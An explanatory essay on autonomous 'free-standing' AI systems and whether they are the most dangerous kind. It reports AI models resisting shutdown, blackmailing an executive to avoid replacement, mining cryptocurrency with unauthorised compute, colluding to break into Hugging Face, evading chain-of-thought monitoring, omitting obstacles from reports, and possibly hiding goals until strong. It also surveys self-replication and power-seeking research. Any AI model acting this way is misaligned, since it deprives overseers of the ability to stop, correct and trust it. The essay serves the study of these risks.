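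A person watching an agent can also learn less than they think. Many companies monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi reviews in detail in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model was better than its predecessor at evading this monitoring in some tests. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Watching such a model still counts as supervision under the definition, but it gives a controller a weaker basis for deciding when to step in.

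### Copying itself and paying its own costs

To operate without human help, an AI system has to find somewhere to run and keep running there. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks based on the steps involved. They cover four areas: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up the model), setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping that copy running for a long time.

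The institute tested five models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of replicating itself. The models could rent computers from cloud companies and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and hosting companies use and to set up copies that would last.

The institute later reported that success on component tasks rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in the two years to 2025. It cautioned that models were still unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. If replication took four steps and a model had an independent 60 per cent chance at each, it would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴). Real steps are not equally hard, so the hardest one may matter more than the average. METR similarly judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max added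 little risk of "rogue replication". Both judgements are older than GPT-6 Astra, and current models would probably do better.

In late 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai found that AI agents could make complete, working copies of themselves. Agents built on a freely downloadable model from Meta succeeded in 50 per cent of trials, and those built on one from Alibaba succeeded in 90 per cent. These trials were easier than the institute's because the researchers supplied the computer and the weights, so the agents did not have to pay for a server, pass an identity check or avoid being found.

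Control over an agent depends largely on who has the model's weights. An agent consists of a model and a program that connects it to tools. Anyone can copy the program, but the weights of the most capable commercial models stay on their developers' servers. A copied program would still have to send each request to the developer, which could close the account. If the agent runs on a freely downloadable model instead, the developer can't cut it off this way.

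There is little evidence so far about AI agents with their own money. The most famous agent with a fortune is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and it later promoted a cryptocurrency whose holders greatly increased the value of its wallet. It could easily have afforded its own server. But its creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after the wallet and could decide what the chatbot posted, so the money did not make it independent of him. Luna, the shop manager, likewise spends money that Andon Labs can take back.

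In another case, an agent obtained resources without permission. Alibaba researchers were training an agent called ROME when the company's security systems reported suspicious traffic. The researchers traced it to ROME, which, without being asked, had diverted some of the processors meant for its training to mining cryptocurrency. Once they knew, they were able to intervene and add restrictions. Mining could in principle pay for the computing an agent needs, but ROME was mining on Alibaba's processors and so still depended on the company.

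None of these agents kept itself running on computers it had found and paid for without human help. Most of the necessary skills exist separately, but no one yet knows whether an agent can combine them for months.

### Experiments with shutting models down

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known shutdown experiments in 2025. A model worked through simple maths problems on an isolated computer. Partway through, it received a message saying that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. The model could allow the shutdown and leave the work unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown program and carry on.

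OpenAI's o3 model interfered with its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions didn't mention shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when they told it to allow itself to be shut down. A larger study by Palisade covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Many models rarely or never interfered, but at least one did so in up to 97 per cent of trials under some versions of the instructions, even though these explicitly told it not to.

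Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models interfered with shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous. The models had been told to finish the problems and to permit shutdown, but not which took priority. When the two researchers specified that allowing shutdown came first, the interference they had reproduced disappeared. On this view, o3 misjudged what its users wanted and put too much weight on finishing the task.

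Palisade's larger study partly supports them, since clearer and stronger instructions did change how often models interfered. But models interfered more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers expect a model to treat as most authoritative, and that is hard to explain by ambiguity alone. The dispute is mainly about motive, which may not matter much to a controller. A system that blocks shutdown to finish a maths problem is as hard to stop as one that blocks it to preserve itself, although a better instruction is more likely to fix the first problem.

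In early 2026 Palisade repeated the experiment with a robot dog controlled by a language model. The dog was patrolling a room when a person pressed a button marked as its off switch. The model took steps to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.

A 2025 Anthropic experiment tested whether models would put pressure on a person instead of tampering with a program. Each model managed email at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately closed off gentler options, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The model blackmailed him far more often when its written reasoning treated the situation as real (55 per cent) than as a test (7 per cent). This makes good behaviour in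 later tests less reassuring, because GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it is being tested.

All these experiments measure whether a model will interfere with an attempt to stop it, not whether it could succeed against a determined person. Palisade's staff could have shut down the isolated computer at any moment, and someone could have picked up the robot dog and removed its battery.

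### The attack on Hugging Face and other incidents

In the most serious documented incident, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, in an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking ability. It then moved to contain them.

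OpenAI and METR published reports in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored, and METR found less evidence that they wanted to steal the answers.

OpenAI had the power to stop the agents throughout, because they were running in its own test. But it lacked another of the four powers of control, knowing what the agents were doing, so it did not stop them during the attack. OpenAI discovered the attack nine days after it started. Hugging Face could defend its own computers but could not switch off agents running on someone else's. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, which it could hardly have carried out if its models were beyond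 its control.

Gebru and Bender (2026) argue in *「超知能」近づく？*, a Japanese edition of their essay for MIT Technology Review, that the summer's hacking incidents were fundamentally security failures. They say that blaming a "runaway model" shifts responsibility from the company to its product. They are right about responsibility, since OpenAI chose to run the test and its isolation measures failed. But the attack required both weak security and capable agents. A less capable program in the same badly isolated test would not have organised hundreds of copies of itself to break into another company.

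The UK AI Security Institute has reported smaller lapses in its own testing. In 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, the agent took at least one action it had no permission to take, for a total of 19 such actions. The institute was running the tests, so it could end any of them. The count does not measure how long each action went unnoticed, which was the main problem in July.

The Meta safety director whose agent kept deleting her emails knew at once what it was doing. She could no longer direct it, but she was still able to stop it by running to the computer where it was working and shutting it down there.

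### Real systems against the four conditions

The table includes the Morris worm for comparison. Several answers are partial because autonomy comes in degrees. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) makes this point about the range between human and AI action.

| System | Plans across varied situations | Runs unsupervised | Has no controller | Needs no continued help |
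|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | No | Yes | Yes, for its first hours | Yes |
| Truth Terminal | Barely | Partly | No, its creator managed it | No |
| Luna, the shop manager | Yes, with frequent mistakes | Partly | No, Andon Labs can close the shop | No |
| ROME, Alibaba's agent | Yes, within its training tasks | Until the security alerts | No | No |
| Models in Palisade's tests | Yes, though the tests needed little planning | No | No, staff could end every trial | No |
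| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Yes | Largely, for days | No, but OpenAI did not know what they were doing | No |

No documented system meets all four conditions. Existing AI agents are furthest from meeting the condition of having no controller. In every case above that involved an intelligent system, someone decided to stop it and was able to. Existing agents are almost as far from running without help, since each one used computers that a person or company provided and could switch off.

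The Morris worm met three of the four conditions, and modern agents meet the fourth, which requires intelligence. A system that met all four would be free-standing. If a hidden one already existed, it would not appear in any table of documented cases, but it would have to be better at sustaining itself than any agent researchers have publicly tested.

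## The argument that such systems are the most dangerous

Since no documented system is free-standing, nobody can measure how much harm one does. The case for ranking such systems as the most dangerous kind of AI therefore rests mainly on an argument, parts of which several researchers have made separately. Put together, it has six premises:

1. The system's goals may differ from what people want.
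2. Most goals give a capable agent a reason to gain resources and to keep anyone from stopping it.
3. Without a controller, nobody corrects the system's errors.
4. Speed and copying enlarge the harm.
5. The harm may be irreversible.
6. Nobody is left to deter or hold to account.

If all six are true, a free-standing system could do more harm than other kinds of AI.

### Goals that differ from ours

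In his essay on rogue AI, Bengio defines an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets its own goals and tries to achieve them. These can be steps towards a goal people gave it, so the charity's book-preserving system qualifies when it decides to rent another server, even though its final goal never changes. Bengio calls an entity fully autonomous if its main goal is to survive and reproduce, and considers this "the most dangerous scenario".

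Bengio then claims that a superintelligent system of this kind, one smarter than all humans, would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. This condition is demanding because most goals that people give to software don't mention humanity at all. A superintelligent system whose only goal was to sell books would count as potentially rogue, even if it were unlikely to go rogue.

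*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways people can fail to give a system a good goal even when they try. In goal misspecification, the stated goal leaves out something people care about, much as a badly written law has loopholes. In goal misgeneralisation, the system behaves well in training but has learned a different goal, which only becomes apparent in new circumstances.

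*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives an example of each. One simulated agent earned rewards for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, and learned to put a bucket over its head so it saw none. Another learned to open chests with keys but came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Someone might also give such a system a dangerous goal on purpose. Bengio thinks the fastest route to a rogue AI would be for someone to build one to kill people. Once the method was widely available, one such person would be enough to create a rogue AI.

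Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, but doubts that this matters much, because even a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about people losing control of their future, or care so much about something else that it outweighed this concern.

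Thorstad considers an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments on them. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. He concludes that systems that understand language are much less likely to take a badly worded goal literally.

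A model's answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a goal and the means to pursue it. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail without being told to. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he notes that many examples of misgeneralised goals come from very simple systems and that none comes close to the disempowerment of humanity. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were not simple, but even their attack was nowhere near an attempt to take control of humanity.

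It is easy to accept that a system's goals may differ from ours, but much harder to show that they would differ enough to cause a catastrophe. The lack of a controller only means that nobody can retrain the system once the difference becomes apparent, and doesn't cause the difference itself.

### Why a capable agent might seek power

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal, as people pursue money. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different final goals would share certain instrumental ones. Bostrom developed this idea, now known as instrumental convergence, in a 2012 paper. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts his list of shared goals, which includes self-preservation, keeping one's current final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Russell illustrates self-preservation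 with a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

Simple systems already show something similar. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders even locked up ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could have used them to get past the hiders' defences. Carlsmith cautions that it is unclear how much planning this involved.

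In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed what they describe as the first formal theory of this tendency. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and always takes the actions that earn the most reward. They define a state's power as how well the agent could do from there on, averaged over many possible sets of rewards.

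For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

The results on shutdown come from counting the ways rewards can be assigned to outcomes. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in room A, in room B or shut down, and it cares only about its average reward in the long run. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. If there were 99 rooms and every reward was different, shutdown would be best in one assignment in 100.

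The main theorem extends this to more complicated environments. It applies to any set of rewards, shuffled among the states in every possible way. One group of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another if relabelling some states would make the smaller group part of the larger. When this is the case, and under certain conditions, at least as many shuffles favour the larger group as favour the smaller one. In Pac-Man, death leads to a single "game over" screen, while survival leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even those that have nothing to do with the game's score.

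This does not prove that AI systems will try to take over the world. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. Their results also assume that agents choose perfectly, which real ones rarely do. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the results to many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing a setting can redirect the agent towards different outcomes. Keeping options open can also be harmless. For example, it gives most robots a reason not to smash a vase, because they couldn't put it back together.

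Carlsmith sets out three conditions that a real system would have to meet before its power-seeking became a serious concern:

- *Advanced capability*: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: its model of the world is accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

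AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, makes plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board. The definition of a free-standing system requires the ability to plan, but neither of the other two conditions.

Carlsmith argues that a system that met all three and planned to achieve a bad objective would seek power by default, because power is useful for almost any objective. He contrasts this with a system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, wrongly sends electricity to only one of two towns. The fault could be very harmful, but the system isn't trying to gain more computers or to prevent engineers from taking it offline.

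One objection is that most people do not seem to want power very much. Carlsmith replies that how much people seek power depends partly on how hard it is to get. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He takes more seriously the possibility that training could produce systems that never consider plans to seek power. Such a system would have to understand that power would help it and consistently ignore this. He thinks this might be difficult to achieve but cannot rule it out.

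### Objections to instrumental convergence

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent, but doubts that power is one of them. *The Veto Variable* summarises his argument as being that randomly chosen desires would only bias an agent towards certain choices, not guarantee them. Thorstad adds that, on Gallow's account, an agent that wanted to keep its options open might have a reason to leave people alone, since disempowering them could leave it with fewer agents to interact with.

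Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that power would help with most goals. A stronger one is that many agents would pursue power. The strongest, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that many agents would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. To illustrate the difference, he says that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

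He makes three criticisms of Turner and colleagues' theorem. First, it is mostly about avoiding shutdown, so it explains why a system already trying to disempower people would be hard to stop, but not why it would try to.

His second criticism uses a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. With enough of these states, the theorem implies that most shuffles of the rewards would send the agent to Dreamland, so the danger would be easy to avoid. If an intelligent agent would instead treat the sheep-counting states as one because they are so alike, then counting states is also a poor way to predict whether it would avoid shutdown.

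Third, the number of possible shuffles doesn't show how likely an agent is to have any particular values. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Shuffling those values would produce someone who preferred robbery, but that doesn't mean he is lucky not to be a robber. His upbringing made some values much more likely than others, and training might do the same for an AI.

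This last criticism is the strongest, because engineers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though they think it may be hard to find any that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorem is best read as showing what to expect if training gives us little influence over a system's goals. Finding out how much influence it gives requires experiments.

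Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the idea against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney models an agent that faces a series of choices and chance events and maximises its expected utility, which is the average value it places on the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes or of probabilities over them. He proves that, under several precise definitions of power, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to choose the option that gives it more power.

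But he also proves that no such measure can rank every pair of options. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6.

| Agent | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
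| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent chooses A mainly to avoid the one bad outcome, while the second chooses B for the best chance of the one good outcome. Without knowing something about an agent's goals, we cannot tell which option offers more of the kind of power it wants.

This problem largely disappears when absolute power is available. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can do at least as well as it could in any other position, whatever its goals are. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence would predict more about a superhuman agent with a good chance of near-absolute power than about one with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and uses up resources. Even then, one agent's power need not reduce anyone else's. For example, if several friends order a pizza and each would go along with anything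 the others suggested, all of them have absolute power over the toppings.

Tarsney's result implies that a system's capability matters more than whether it has a controller. A system that sells books online and has no chance of taking over the world has much less reason to try than one that could outwit every government. A free-standing system has already escaped shutdown, at least for now, so self-preservation would mainly give it a reason to stop people regaining control, perhaps by hiding or making more copies of itself.

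### Errors that nobody corrects

The off-switch game, a model published in 2017 by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, helps show the value of a human controller. In it, a machine is considering an action but doesn't know how good it would be for a person. The machine can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. The expected values are:

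- acting alone: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2
- doing nothing: 0
- deferring to an informed person: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

Deferring is best because the person allows the action when it is good and prevents it when it is bad.

This result assumes that the person knows the true value of the action and decides accordingly, that asking has no downside, and that the machine aims to do what is best for the person and takes its own uncertainty into account. The first assumption can be weakened considerably. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6 − 1.4e. That is still better than doing nothing as long as the person is wrong less than about 43 per cent of the time.

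It is harder to drop the assumption that the machine knows it is uncertain. A machine that is wrongly sure the action is worth +1 assigns no value to asking. But if the true probabilities are still 0.6 and 0.4, people can expect −0.2 when the machine acts alone and 0.6 when somebody can veto the action. A controller is therefore worth 0.8, and is needed because the machine is overconfident. A system with no controller might still ask people for advice, but nobody could make it follow the advice.

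Even a small chance of error adds up over many actions. Suppose a system has a 0.1 per cent chance of making a serious error each time it acts, and that the errors are independent. Over 1,000 actions, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

If a reviewer checks every action and catches nine errors in ten, the chance per action falls to 0.01 per cent, and the chance over 1,000 actions becomes

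1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10 per cent.

Even with the reviewer, the chance is back to about 63 per cent after 10,000 actions. If the same reviewer checks only one action in ten, chosen at random, the chance over 1,000 actions is about 60 per cent, barely better than with no reviewer. A controller who never looks at a system provides little of the benefit of review, though they can still stop it after the first disaster.

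Real errors are often correlated. Suppose instead that there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the system has a flaw that makes every action go seriously wrong, and that otherwise it makes no serious errors. The chance of any serious error over 1,000 actions is then only 0.1 per cent, but if the flaw is there, all 1,000 actions go wrong. The expected number of errors is one, as in the independent case. A controller is especially valuable when one flaw causes repeated errors, because correcting it once can prevent hundreds more.

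A capable system could correct many of its own mistakes, but it needs someone else to correct those that count as success by its own standard, such as the book-preserving system's defiance of the court order. A free-standing system has nobody who can correct them.

### Speed and copies

Carlsmith, drawing on Bostrom, compares the speeds of computers and brains. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip can run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as fast. Signals between computers can travel about a million times as fast as signals along nerves. These figures don't measure how fast a computer thinks, because it may need an enormous number of cycles to write a single sentence. METR measured a far smaller speed advantage on whole tasks, though still enough to make close supervision difficult.

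Copying may matter more. Bengio points out that an AI system could run on as many computers as it could access, and that all the copies could pool what they learned. Software can pass on a new skill almost immediately, while a person who learns to pick a lock has to teach others one at a time.

Suppose a system runs 1,000 copies of itself, each copy acts once a minute, and each action has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious error. Together, the copies will make about one serious error every minute. A person who needs five minutes to review an action can check only 12 of their 60,000 actions each hour. The copies also share any flaw in the original, so they might all make the same mistake at once.

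Running copies of an AI system takes a lot of power. Bengio contrasts the roughly 12 watts a human brain uses with the million or so watts a cluster of 10,000 chips needs. A system with no human controller would have to buy or steal that power, and using so much might lead people to detect it. However fast it could plan, it would also have to wait for physical processes, such as a parcel being delivered or a bacterial culture growing.

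A system can act quickly and copy itself whether or not it has a controller. The many agents in OpenAI's July test had a controller that could stop them. Copying doesn't require intelligence either, as the Morris worm showed. But copies of a capable system, unlike the worm's, could try different plans and share which ones worked.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Even a simple program could cause irreversible harm, for example by publishing someone's medical records or switching off a patient's ventilator. The argument about free-standing systems depends on worse harms, namely a permanent loss of human control or the death of everyone.

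Carlsmith compares an AI that seeks power with a nuclear accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or adapt to containment efforts, the way a capable system trying to keep its power might. He is less worried about a system that doesn't seek power, because the power it already has limits the harm it can do, and people should be able to notice and correct the problem before it threatens humanity's future.

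The absence of a controller weakens part of that reassurance. People might notice that a free-standing system was doing harm and still be unable to correct it, even if it did not seek power. The harm could continue for years. But it would still be limited by what the system could do, so an uncontrollable bookselling system could do only the kinds of harm that a bookseller can.

People may also regain control of a system that is beyond control today. The consultant's forgotten agent stops being free-standing as soon as somebody finds it. A system would need very high capability to make the loss of control permanent, because it would have to defeat every later attempt to stop it, including attempts that used better technology. Causing extinction would also require very high capability, because the system would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live.

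People might not get much warning. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system weaker than humanity would have a reason to hide its goals and behave well until it was strong enough to win, which AI researchers call a "treacherous turn". But they add that a system that expected a newer version to replace it might act early, without being sure of success. If it failed, people could learn of the danger while they could still respond.

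### Nobody to deter or hold to account

Bengio and colleagues think an agreement with an AI system that people could not control could work only while each side needed the other or could seriously hurt it. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because an attack would destroy both. A predator has a reason not to hunt its prey to extinction, because it would then starve. Because companies are building AI to do the same work as people, Bengio and colleagues think a better comparison is an invasive species, which has no such reason to spare the native species it displaces.

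A system that still depended on human labour would be more like the predator. But Cotra's discussion of self-sufficiency suggests that such a system might need people to continue their work without needing them to be free.

A free-standing system is hard to deter almost by definition, because anyone who could reliably change its behaviour by threatening to seize its money or servers would be able to direct it, at least partly. A threat might still work occasionally. For example, a system might give up one server to avoid losing ten.

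Accountability applies to the people behind the system, but the responsibility gap may make it hard to blame any of them. The threat of punishment also would not deter someone who wanted to destroy humanity and expected to die too.

An AI system with no human controller lacks one restraint, because there is nobody to deter. How much that matters depends on what the system could do without that restraint, just as a hurricane is dangerous and a drizzle is not, although neither can be deterred.

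### Which premises depend on having no controller

| Premise | Follows from having no controller? | Needs high capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Goals may differ from ours | No | No |
| Most goals give reasons to seek power | No | Yes, including strategic awareness |
| Nobody corrects errors | Yes | No |
| Speed and copying enlarge the harm | No | Not for copying itself, but for adaptable copies |
| The harm may be irreversible | Partly, because nobody can intervene for now | Yes, for permanent loss of control or extinction |
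| Nobody to deter or hold to account | Largely | No |

Suppose an agent sells horoscopes by email. It plans well enough to find customers, pays for its own hosting and moves whenever a hosting company removes it. Nobody has managed to trace it, so it is free-standing. It charges some customers twice, and nobody can correct this or be sued for it. But it has no realistic way to gain much power and knows too little about the world to look for one, so it could run for twenty years and do less damage than an ordinary fraudster.

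At the other extreme is a hypothetical system that designs viruses better than any human expert and is supervised by twenty people in a secure laboratory. They read its plans, approve each experiment and can switch it off. Careful, well-intentioned supervisors will catch many of its errors. But if they want to start a pandemic, the system could help them kill millions of people while remaining under their control throughout, and that control would make the attack easier.

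The supervised system is far more dangerous than the horoscope seller, so some systems with a controller are more dangerous than some free-standing ones. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, list three ways AI might lead to a global catastrophe: loss of control, people using AI to fight more destructive wars, and AI speeding up dangerous science. The last two can happen while every system is under its owner's control.

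A fairer comparison would hold capability fixed. If the virus-designing system escaped from its laboratory, it would keep its skills, but the staff there could no longer block a bad experiment or retrain it. Losing its controllers would therefore make the system more dangerous if they were careful, but might make it safer if they were murderous and its own goals were milder than theirs. The argument is strongest for a highly capable system whose goals are worse than those of the people who might otherwise control it.

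The laboratory's system could also become free-standing. It might meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions, and a badly chosen goal could then give it a reason to deceive its supervisors and escape. A very capable supervised system is dangerous partly because the supervision might fail.

### How severe and how likely

There is good reason to think the worst outcome would be extremely severe. If a system could defeat every attempt to stop it, and its goals left no room for human survival, the harm could extend to human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe loss of control over a superhuman, autonomous AGI as the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction, and they consider nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly. But people who used a controlled system to kill everyone could in principle do equally severe harm, so free-standing systems may be tied for most dangerous.

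The six premises provide much less information about likelihood. At least four things would have to happen: somebody builds a sufficiently capable system, it ends up without a controller, its goals differ badly enough from ours, and it succeeds against human resistance. If each has a 90 per cent chance, given that the ones before it have happened, the chance of all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. At 50 per cent each it is about 6 per cent, and at 10 per cent each it is 1 in 10,000. Reasonable people could disagree about each of these numbers.

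Some researchers who defend the argument qualify their claims. Bengio accepts that even if a dangerous AI could be built, it might not be. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real systems will resemble randomly chosen ones, and he thinks it is unclear whether aligning those systems will be difficult. Bengio and colleagues describe the risk as extremely severe but of unknown likelihood. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which people should avoid potentially catastrophic experiments until they have carefully assessed the danger.

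That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't settle where free-standing systems belong in a ranking that combines severity with likelihood, because such a ranking requires probability estimates.

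## Where published risk rankings place such systems

A risk ranking can order kinds of AI system, uses of AI, or causes of harm. "Free-standing" describes a kind of system, so rankings of uses or causes can place such systems only indirectly.

Two rankings of the same hazards can also disagree because one is based on severity and the other on expected harm, which depends on likelihood as well as severity. Four published rankings put autonomy at or near the top, but none includes a probability estimate, so they don't show which hazards have the greatest expected harm.

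### Rankings that put autonomy at the top

Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face sort agents into five levels by how much of a program the model controls. In a "simple processor", the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. A "router" lets the model choose between branches that people wrote. At the "tool call" level, the model picks a tool and the settings to run it with. A "multi-step agent" also decides what to do next and whether to continue, though people still decide which functions exist. A "fully autonomous agent" writes and runs new code, so people no longer decide which functions exist.

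To see how risk changes between levels, they collected descriptions of agents from research papers, product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They grouped the recurring benefits and harms under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency. For each value, they considered whether more autonomy would increase the risks, the benefits or both. They also noted risks that come from the underlying model and so exist at every level.

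They mark risk as rising with autonomy for nine of the 14 values, including privacy, safety and security. For the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), they think benefits might rise as well. For example, an accurate agent saves its user more time if it can finish more of the work alone, but an inaccurate one can leave a long chain of mistakes for someone to fix.

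Security is the clearest reason the top level might be different. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can block the agent from communicating with outsiders. A top-level agent writes its own code, so it might create a way to communicate that the developers never thought to block.

The method shows the direction of a change in risk but not its size. It has no weights or probabilities, so nobody can use it to judge whether a small gain in efficiency is worth a small loss of privacy. Some entries are also poorly explained. Mitchell and colleagues mark the risk from humanlike behaviour as rising with autonomy, but explain only that it is present at every level. Their conclusion that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" is hard to reconcile with the five values for which they expect benefits to grow with autonomy, unless a multi-step agent could already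 provide nearly all of those benefits.

They support their case with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. The incident is a good argument for human checks on important decisions. But the computers that raised the alarm had almost no autonomy on the five-level scale and were dangerous because of the weapons that depended on them.

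Aguirre avoids part of this problem by ranking systems on three properties together. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex real-world actions, without significant human oversight. It has strong generality if it has a wide scope, does things nobody specifically trained it to do, and can learn new tasks. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best or, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

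His essay proposes legal requirements for each tier. Several involve a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

| Tier | Systems in it | Required before training | Required before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use, and may include an approved safety case |
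| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below authorised levels, and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing that limit, and specifications covering cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch nobody can remove, alignment with human values and resistance to malicious use |
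| RT-4 | Strong in all three, and above a limit on computing | Prohibited unless an international agreement lifts the limit | Prohibited on the same terms |

The limit is 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model, or 10²⁰ a second for running it.

A system that is strong only in autonomy, such as a simple trading bot, falls in RT-1. So does GPT-4, which Aguirre considers general but neither strongly autonomous nor strongly intelligent. MuZero, a program that learned to play many games without being told the rules, is strong in generality and intelligence, so it belongs in RT-2 even under constant human supervision. Aguirre's proposed liability rules also depend on autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, but could return to ordinary liability by making a system weak, narrow or passive.

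These tiers fit the earlier argument about free-standing systems better than a scale of autonomy does, because most of the worst outcomes in that argument require high capability. But the tiers don't measure whether a system has a controller. The untraceable horoscope seller would probably be in RT-1 or RT-2, since it has no expert-level skill. A far more capable system in RT-3 could have a working kill switch. Aguirre's rules would require one for deployment, so a free-standing system in RT-3 would be illegal, but it would not have a tier of its own.

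*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* makes the more formal claim that systems with more autonomy pose all the risks of systems with less, plus new ones. The paper uses six levels of autonomy, starting with a system that always gives the same output for the same input and whose workings a supervisor can observe. People can misuse even systems near the bottom of the scale. Systems that learn while running can also learn to exploit flaws in the way people score them. Systems that work with other agents might deceive or persuade them. The top level consists of "autopoietic" systems, which can modify or copy themselves and might break out of the sealed environment meant to contain them.

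The six levels do not quite support the claim. A supervisor can observe how a level 3 system reaches its outputs but not how a level 2 system does, so any risk that comes from hidden workings should disappear from level 2 to level 3. The Morris worm is also an awkward case because it copied itself, which only systems at the top level are supposed to do, but could not learn, deceive or persuade.

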